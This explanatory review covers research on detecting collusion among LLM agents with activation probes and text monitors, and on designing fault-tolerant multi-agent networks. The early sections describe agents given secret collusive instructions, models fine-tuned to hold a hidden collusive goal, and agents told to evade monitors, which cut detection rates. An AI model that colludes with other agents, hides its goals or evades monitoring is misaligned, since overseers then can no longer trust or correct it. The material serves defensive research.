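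To estimate how much collusion a monitor could detect by reading text, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. Three people independently labelled 60 messages, and the majority label matched the model's for 97% of them. A classifier then looked for collusion using every agent's public position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of attempts overall and none of those in which the colluders never argued for the target. The refuser-trained probe caught 77% of the attempts in which the colluders never argued for the target.

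Mohsin and Rahman describe this classifier as the best possible reader of what agents argue for in public, but it is not an upper limit on all text monitors. In the same test, a word-based classifier caught 20% of attempts and a Mistral-based judge caught 25%, presumably because wording and tone contain clues that positions alone do not. Their proposed control, measuring how much evidence the public record holds before comparing probes with text readers, is sensible, but their own estimate of that amount seems too low.

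### What remains without the instruction

Two experiments tested whether activations contain anything beyond the instruction.

In the first, every agent given a secret instruction was also told that it could choose whether to follow it. By the main criterion, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell these groups apart cannot rely on the instruction, because both received it. The table shows the single-agent AUROC of this choice-trained probe and the refuser-trained one.

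| Comparison | Refuser-trained probe | Choice-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instructions and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice, agents that joined and agents that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The 0.98 may partly come from the agents' private messages, in which they state their decision. The 0.73 is better evidence that the activations contain information about the decision itself, because it was obtained without those messages.

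For a working monitor, 0.73 is weak. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 7% of colluders.

With the full context, the choice-trained probe did better as a monitor of whole groups, but it still missed most attempts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 19% before the vote, and 45% after Mohsin and Rahman added more kinds of innocent agents to its training. With 10 collusive conversations among 1,010, the retrained probe would catch four or five and raise ten false alarms. Adding more examples of agents that joined the collusion helped little. The most common mistake was flagging honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

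The second experiment put the goal into the model's weights. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluders that had followed their instruction, with the instruction removed, and another copy on replies from honest coordinators. In new scenarios, every agent received the same honest prompt. The first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time in a pilot, and the second never did.

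The refuser-trained probe separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the choice-trained probe reached 0.93. Both probes also worked on messages written before any coalition member had argued for the target in public, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.89. The refuser-trained probe therefore responds to more than the words of an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it detects an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, whatever its source.

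The fine-tuned copies may also differ in some other way, such as a writing habit learned from the colluders' replies. The test covered only ten scenarios. Despite the high AUROC, neither probe was a usable alarm at the threshold set on earlier data. The refuser-trained probe flagged every group with the hidden goal, but also 21% of groups with the honest copy and 28% with the original model. The choice-trained probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the hidden goal.

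### Collusion that nobody asked for

These agents still learned to collude from instructions, directly or through training. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on unprompted behaviour with a task devised by Shi and colleagues. Two agents review each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault stops them from sending enough of it to be checked. Some agents approve the work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best, Sorted Concatenation, reached 0.73.

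Rose and colleagues counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive because at least one agent improperly approved work, but a language model found agents openly discussing collusion in only two of those rounds. They acknowledge that the other rounds may reflect poor judgement, in which case we should not expect a probe for collusion to detect them.

Mohsin and Rahman got almost the opposite result for text on episodes that Shi and colleagues released. Their probe performed at chance (0.50), but a classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because those agents discussed the collusion openly. Whether text is enough to detect collusion evidently depends on the episodes. Neither test gives much reason to trust current probes to detect unprompted collusion.

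### Coalitions of unknown size

A practical monitor cannot assume, as Deception Split does, that there are two colluders. Mohsin and Rahman adapted a scan statistic, a method developed for finding unusual clusters on maps. For each possible coalition $C$, it compares the members' average score with everyone else's and adjusts for the size of both groups:

$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/(n-|C|)}}$$

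The monitor picks the coalition with the highest value as its suspects. For each size, the highest-value coalition consists of the agents with the highest scores, so the monitor only has to check $n-1$ groups. Suppose the five code reviewers have scores of 2.2 (Speed), 2.0 (Testing), 1.8 (Logic), 0.2 (Security) and 0.0 (Lead).

| Suspected coalition | Difference in averages | $S(C)$ |
|---|---|---|
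| Speed | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Speed, Testing | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Speed, Testing, Logic | 1.90 | 2.08 |
| Speed, Testing, Logic, Security | 1.55 | 1.39 |

The scan correctly stops at three. Using scores from the refuser-trained probe, it identified the exact coalition before the vote in nearly all cases. But it can only find agents that the probe scores highly, and here those are mostly the ones with a secret instruction.

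The monitor can also run during the conversation and raise an alarm in the first round whose score passes a threshold. A version that used the highest score in the latest round caught 93% of attempts, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. It usually caught them in the round when the instruction arrived, as expected if it mainly detects instructions.

Because false alarms add up over the rounds, Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless conversations should trigger one at any point. That rate held only when they chose the threshold on prompts worded differently from the training prompts. Even then, moving the monitor between committees and code review with the same threshold raised the false-alarm rate to 2.5–4%. The operator can correct this by resetting the threshold on harmless conversations from the new task.

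Rose and colleagues describe another way to control false alarms, which they have not yet tested at scale. The monitor starts with an evidence total $W$ of 1. Each round, it calculates a $p$-value, the probability that harmless agents would look at least this suspicious, and multiplies $W$ by

$$F(p) = \frac{1 - p + p\ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}$$

A round with $p = 0.01$ multiplies $W$ by about 4.5, while an ordinary round with $p = 0.5$ multiplies it by 0.64. The monitor raises an alarm when $W$ reaches 100, which takes four rounds in a row at $p = 0.01$. If nobody is colluding, the chance that $W$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the conversation lasts. This bound holds only if each $p$-value is valid given all earlier rounds, and unfamiliar prompts or tasks could make the $p$-values wrong.

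Agents may also try to evade the monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman told all agents that a monitor was watching their messages and activations, the share of collusion attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, because the warning had lowered all agents' scores. Agents trained to evade the monitor, rather than just told to, might do so more successfully.

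## Can a network be designed to withstand bad agents?

Fault-tolerant design aims to let the honest agents reach a sound result without knowing which agents are bad, whereas a monitor has to identify them. Computer scientists studied fault tolerance long before language models existed, and their results give the number of agents and links a network needs to achieve it.

### Traitors and independent routes

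*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. The traitors are Byzantine agents, so they may tell different generals different things.

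Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor among them. Suppose Lead sends an order to Logic and Testing. Logic receives "approve" from Lead, but Testing reports that Lead told it "reject". Either Testing is lying or Lead gave two different orders, and Logic cannot tell which. Lecture slides from Imperial College London state that coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals. Five reviewers who can all write to one another can therefore withstand one traitor but not two. This limit assumes unsigned messages. With signatures, Testing would have to support its report with a "reject" order signed by Lead.

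A network's resistance to bad agents depends on its links as well as the number of agents. If Security's report can reach Logic by three routes that share no agent in between, one compromised agent can alter only one copy, and the other two still match. With two such routes, Logic may receive two conflicting copies and have no reason to prefer either. A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits it. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) explains that, in general, $F$ attackers can prevent agreement if connectivity is $2F$ or less. The star has a connectivity of 1 because every route between two leaves goes through Lead.

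### When agents know only their neighbours

Methods that compare independent routes require agents to know something about the rest of the network. LeBlanc and colleagues studied a simpler rule that needs only local information. Each agent holds a number, such as a temperature reading. In every round, it looks at its neighbours' values, discards up to $F$ of the highest that are above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest that are below it, then averages the rest with its own. For example, if $F = 1$ and an agent holding 7 has neighbours that report 2, 6, 8 and 30, it drops 2 and 30 and stays at 7. If each honest agent has at most $F$ bad neighbours, the honest agents' values always stay within the range they started in.

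Staying in that range does not guarantee agreement. Suppose eight honest agents form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. The connectivity is 5, which is enough to withstand two attackers by the rule above. But if one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20 and $F = 2$, every agent discards both values it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree.

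The network lacks an agent with enough direct links to the other side. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group.

The star of five is 1-robust. Lead can belong to only one of the two groups, so the other consists entirely of leaves, and each leaf has Lead as an outside neighbour. The star is not 2-robust, because the two groups could be Logic alone and Testing alone, and each of these has only one neighbour.

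The complete graph of five agents is 3-robust. Of any two separate groups, at least one has no more than two members, so each agent in it has at least three neighbours outside the group. The graph is not 4-robust, because when the groups have two and three members, no agent has more than three neighbours outside its own group. No network of $n$ agents can be more than $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust (half of $n$, rounded up), according to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025).

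The measure also shows how much robustness a network can lose when monitors prune edges. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) proves that removing up to $k$ incoming links from every agent lowers $r$ by at most $k$. If a monitor silences one reviewer in the complete graph, the network is still at least 2-robust.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Averaging works for temperatures, but averaging two answers to a mathematics problem usually gives a wrong answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, ICML 2026) adapts the filtering idea to language models with a method called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). SAC has no leader, so it avoids the delays that a series of compromised leaders can cause. The method in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) also has no leader, but it assigns answering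 and evaluating to separate agents, whereas every agent in SAC does both.

Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer by solving the problem itself and comparing. It ignores any confidence the neighbour claims.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the $F$ lowest, or all of them if there are fewer.
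4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer, which may be the old one.

Suppose $F = 2$ and an attacker controls Speed. Logic scores its own answer 0.7, Speed's 0.2, Lead's 0.6, Testing's 0.8 and Security's 0.9. It discards the answers from Speed and Lead, so it loses one honest answer but keeps two. If Speed's false answer had been convincing enough to score 0.95, Logic would have kept it and seen it at the top of the list.

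### What the robustness condition guarantees

Lee and colleagues require the network to be $(F+1)$-robust, where $F$ is the largest number of bad neighbours any reliable agent has. The classical condition for local filtering is stricter and requires $(2F+1)$-robustness. The table shows how many bad neighbours per agent each condition allows in a team of five.

| Network of five | Directed links | $r$ | Allowed by $2F+1$ | Allowed by $F+1$ |
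|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain or star | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three agents all linked, two more each linked to two of them | 14 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete, with one pair unlinked | 18 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Complete | 20 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

SAC's looser condition comes with a weaker guarantee. Each agent has at least one neighbour left after filtering, and every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. The answers it keeps can still be false, because a false answer can score well.

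The neighbour that remains may also be the attacker. Suppose $F = 1$ and Logic has two neighbours, an honest Security and a compromised Speed. If Logic gives Security's answer the lower score and discards it, Speed is Logic's only source. With three neighbours, Logic could discard one answer and still have at least one honest neighbour, which is what the classical $2F+1$ condition is meant to ensure.

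Lee and colleagues also prove that, after filtering, at least one agent can reach all the others. They infer that the reliable agents remain connected to each other, but this follows only if the filter removes the bad agents' answers and not the reliable agents' answers.

SAC therefore depends on agents' ability to recognise a correct answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. The method also requires questions with a definite correct answer. "Is this code safe?" has one in principle, but an agent that cannot find a security hole has no good basis for scoring the answer of an agent that found it.

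### How SAC performed

Most tests used seven agents: four running on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one adversary. Lee and colleagues counted the weak agents as faulty along with the adversary, so they set $F = 3$. This requires a 4-robust network, the highest robustness possible with seven agents. They compared SAC with CP-WBFT, an earlier method in which agents favour answers from the senders who report the most confidence. The adversary sent answers to unrelated questions and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table gives the accuracy of individual agents before discussion and after six rounds in the complete graph.

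| Questions | Strong model | Strong agents, CP-WBFT | Strong agents, SAC | Weak agents, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% |
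| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% | none in the team |

SAC contained the adversary far better than CP-WBFT, and results were similar in two sparser 4-robust networks. But the attack exploits CP-WBFT's reliance on reported confidence, which SAC does not use. The adversary also gave an answer to an unrelated question, which is easy to reject. A persuasive wrong answer would be a much harder test. Lee and colleagues list the single type of adversary among their limitations.

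The strong agents often did no better than they would have alone. In the HMMT test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries. All four solved every problem before any discussion, so a majority vote at that point would have been right every time. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right on 93% of problems.

The result for GPT-5 also depends on when the discussion ends. In the complete graph, its accuracy fell from 83% to 67% after the first round, stayed at or below 80% through the fifth, and recovered only in the sixth.

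In a smaller test on 30 mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues kept four strong agents and replaced weak agents with adversaries, raising the number of adversaries from one to three. Under SAC, the honest majority answered 83% to 97% of problems correctly across the three topologies, and accuracy did not fall steadily as adversaries were added. They did not test networks below the required robustness, so the experiments do not show whether the results depended on meeting that requirement.

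### Learning a topology that tolerates errors

The robustness condition is designed for the worst case. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, which appeared at the AAAI conference, looked for networks that do well on average when agents fail at random. In every round, each agent has the same probability $p$ of giving a random response, independently of the others. If $a(p)$ is the team's accuracy at error rate $p$, its resilience is

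$$R = \frac{1}{a(0)}\int_0^1 a(p)\,dp$$

Zhou and colleagues estimate the integral from a team's accuracy at six error rates between 0 and 1. Suppose a team's accuracy is 80% without errors and falls to 78%, 72%, 60%, 40% and 10% as $p$ rises in steps of 0.2. Its resilience is then about 0.74. Dividing by $a(0)$ means that a worse team can score higher. A team with accuracies of 40%, 40%, 38%, 34%, 26% and 10% at the same error rates has a resilience of about 0.82, although it is never more accurate than the first team.

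Measuring the resilience of one ten-agent team can take hours, so ResMAS trains a graph neural network to predict it. Given a topology and a problem, the model predicts whether the team will answer correctly at each of five error rates. Its predictions were correct 86% of the time on examples held back from training.

Its predictions then help train a topology generator, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The generator first learns to write valid networks by imitating random ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for networks with high predicted resilience and penalises it for networks that are invalid or have too many links.

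ResMAS also adapts each agent's prompt to its position in the network. It runs the team on 32 practice questions and records when an agent corrects itself after reading its neighbours' answers and when those answers mislead it. GPT-4o-mini then rewrites the agent's prompt using these cases and the neighbours' prompts. In one example, the new prompt includes an instruction to look for valid insights but be wary of misleading information, much like the Challenger text that helped Huang and colleagues' coding teams.

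Zhou and colleagues tested teams of 10, 15 and 20 agents with three link budgets each. The table shows the average resilience across these nine settings.

| Method | What it optimises | Mathematics (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Designer | Topology | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| OPRO | Prompt, random topology | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| TextGrad | Prompt, random topology | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
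| GPTSwarm | Both | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ResMAS | Both | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

ResMAS had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of task and setting. It beat the next-best method by about 0.03 on average and 0.09 at most. On mathematics and general knowledge, a random network with an improved prompt did far better than G-Designer's optimised network with a basic prompt, so wording seems to matter more than topology on those tasks. Removing either the topology stage or the prompt stage from ResMAS lowered its resilience on all three tasks.

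The generated topologies also worked on programming problems that were not part of the training, and with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini agents. For these tests, Zhou and colleagues re-optimised the prompts but did not retrain the generator. ResMAS again did better than the other methods that optimise topology.

ResMAS did not test deliberate attackers, and random errors are much easier to outvote. Suppose ten agents answer a question with ten options. If five are right and five answer at random, the wrong answers usually scatter and the right one wins easily. If an attacker instead makes the five random agents agree on one wrong answer, the vote is tied. Some ResMAS networks have only as many one-way links as agents, so each agent reads one other agent's messages on average. Such a network is at most 1-robust and meets neither robustness condition for even one bad neighbour.

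### Agents that notice betrayal and keep cooperating

An agent also has to act on what it learns about its neighbours. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested this with a four-player Stag Hunt. In each round, every player broadcasts one word and then chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. A player that hunts hare always gets 3, and a player that hunts stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts hare. Hunting stag therefore has a higher expected score than hunting hare only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will hunt stag too.

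The study covers six model families in 720 trials of five rounds each. In the main attack, one player is a script that always announces "stag" and always hunts hare. No group can succeed against it, so the zero rate of group success that El Mir and colleagues report is a consequence of the rules. The informative result is what the other players do. In the first line-up, 98% of their choices were stag in round one, before any betrayal. The share fell to 43% in round two and averaged 38% over the last four rounds, although hunting stag could no longer earn anything. (The study's headline figure of 50% includes the first round.)

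Agents' responses to betrayal depended heavily on the model. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched permanently to hunting hare and earned 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag and earned 0.45. After four betrayals, one Qwen agent noted that a player had consistently hunted hare but reasoned that the repeated friendly words might show growing trust. GPT-4o always switched permanently after a betrayal in some line-ups of four but usually did not in groups of five and six, so an agent's behaviour may depend on its teammates.

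El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents detect betrayal within one round. The evidence is stronger for the models that stopped cooperating. Across all experiments, Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned betrayal in 88% to 92% of their written reasoning, but Qwen and Llama did so in only 16% to 21%.

A less predictable traitor caused another kind of failure. When the scripted traitor hunted hare only half the time, the other three players averaged 2.37 points per round. They would have averaged 5 if all three had always hunted stag, and 3 if all three had switched to hare. They scored lower because they did not adapt together.

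In games with no traitor, El Mir and colleagues also limited whose messages each player could read by arranging the players in a ring or a star. The table shows how often all four hunted stag.

| Who reads whom | Limits explained to players | Limits applied silently |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Missing messages alone did not prevent cooperation, since the silent ring succeeded every time. El Mir and colleagues suggest that players worry about hidden messages when they know about them. But the prompts also differed in other ways. The one that explained the limits included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The silent one omitted the number of players. Even when no messages were hidden, success was 70% with one prompt and 100% with the other. The experiment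 shows that the description of a network can matter more than its links, but it does not identify which part of the description made the difference.

They also report that a traitor and a restricted network make each other's effects worse, but their figures support this only for a traitor at the hub. In the star with explained limits, players hunted stag 24% of the time without a traitor, 28% with a traitor at a leaf and 13% with one at the hub. Against the scripted traitor, players earned more in the star (2.2 to 2.6 points per round) than when everyone could read everyone (1.5), because fewer of them kept hunting stag in vain.

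SAC avoids part of this problem by having a program discard the low-scoring answers, so the agent cannot choose to keep them, though the agent still assigns the scores.

### Copies of one model

Fault-tolerant designs work only if the number of bad agents stays within a limit. That is plausible when faults are independent, but copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a single malicious web page may mislead all of them.

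Suppose each of five reviewers is wrong about 20% of code changes. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all fail on the same changes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so five reviewers are no better than one. If a shared weakness misleads all five on 10% of changes and their remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. Adding more reviewers with the same weakness cannot bring this below 10%.

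Shared weaknesses also undermine filtering. If only Security runs on a different model and recognises the hole in the password-reset page, the other four agents may all score its answer lowest and discard it. $F$ is then effectively 4, which is more than any network of five agents can withstand.

The experiments barely address errors that agents share. The agents in a ResMAS team share one model, but their simulated errors are independent by design. In the SAC tests, the strong agents were copies of one model that was usually right. Using different models would make shared errors less likely, though the Stag Hunt results suggest it could also make a team's reaction to betrayal harder to predict.

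### What extra links cost

SAC needs $n(1+2T)$ model calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, because each agent answers once, then scores and rewrites in every round. Seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent only answers once. This count assumes that an agent scores all its neighbours' answers in a single call, so adding links increases the amount of text but not the number of calls. The table shows how much text a team of 50 would read per round if each answer had 300 tokens and each agent read its neighbours' answers once. SAC agents would read more than this, because they reread the answers they keep.

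| Network of 50 | Directed links | $r$ | Tokens read per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 98 | 1 | 29,400 |
| Sparse 2-robust network | 194 | 2 | 58,200 |
| Fewest links for maximum robustness | about 1,830 | 25 | about 549,000 |
| Complete | 2,450 | 25 | 735,000 |

The sparse network starts with three agents that are all linked and connects each further agent to two existing ones. It meets SAC's condition for one bad neighbour per agent with about twice as many links as a star. Lee and Panagou's design with the fewest links for maximum robustness still needs about three quarters of the links in a complete graph.

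More links do not always make a team more tolerant of random errors. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the number of links in ResMAS teams, average resilience rose only from 0.81 to 0.82.

Links also expose information. In an $r$-robust network, every agent has at least $r$ neighbours, so a compromised agent can read messages from at least $r$ others and send its own to them. Filtering may stop the other agents from believing what it writes, but the compromised agent can still read their messages.
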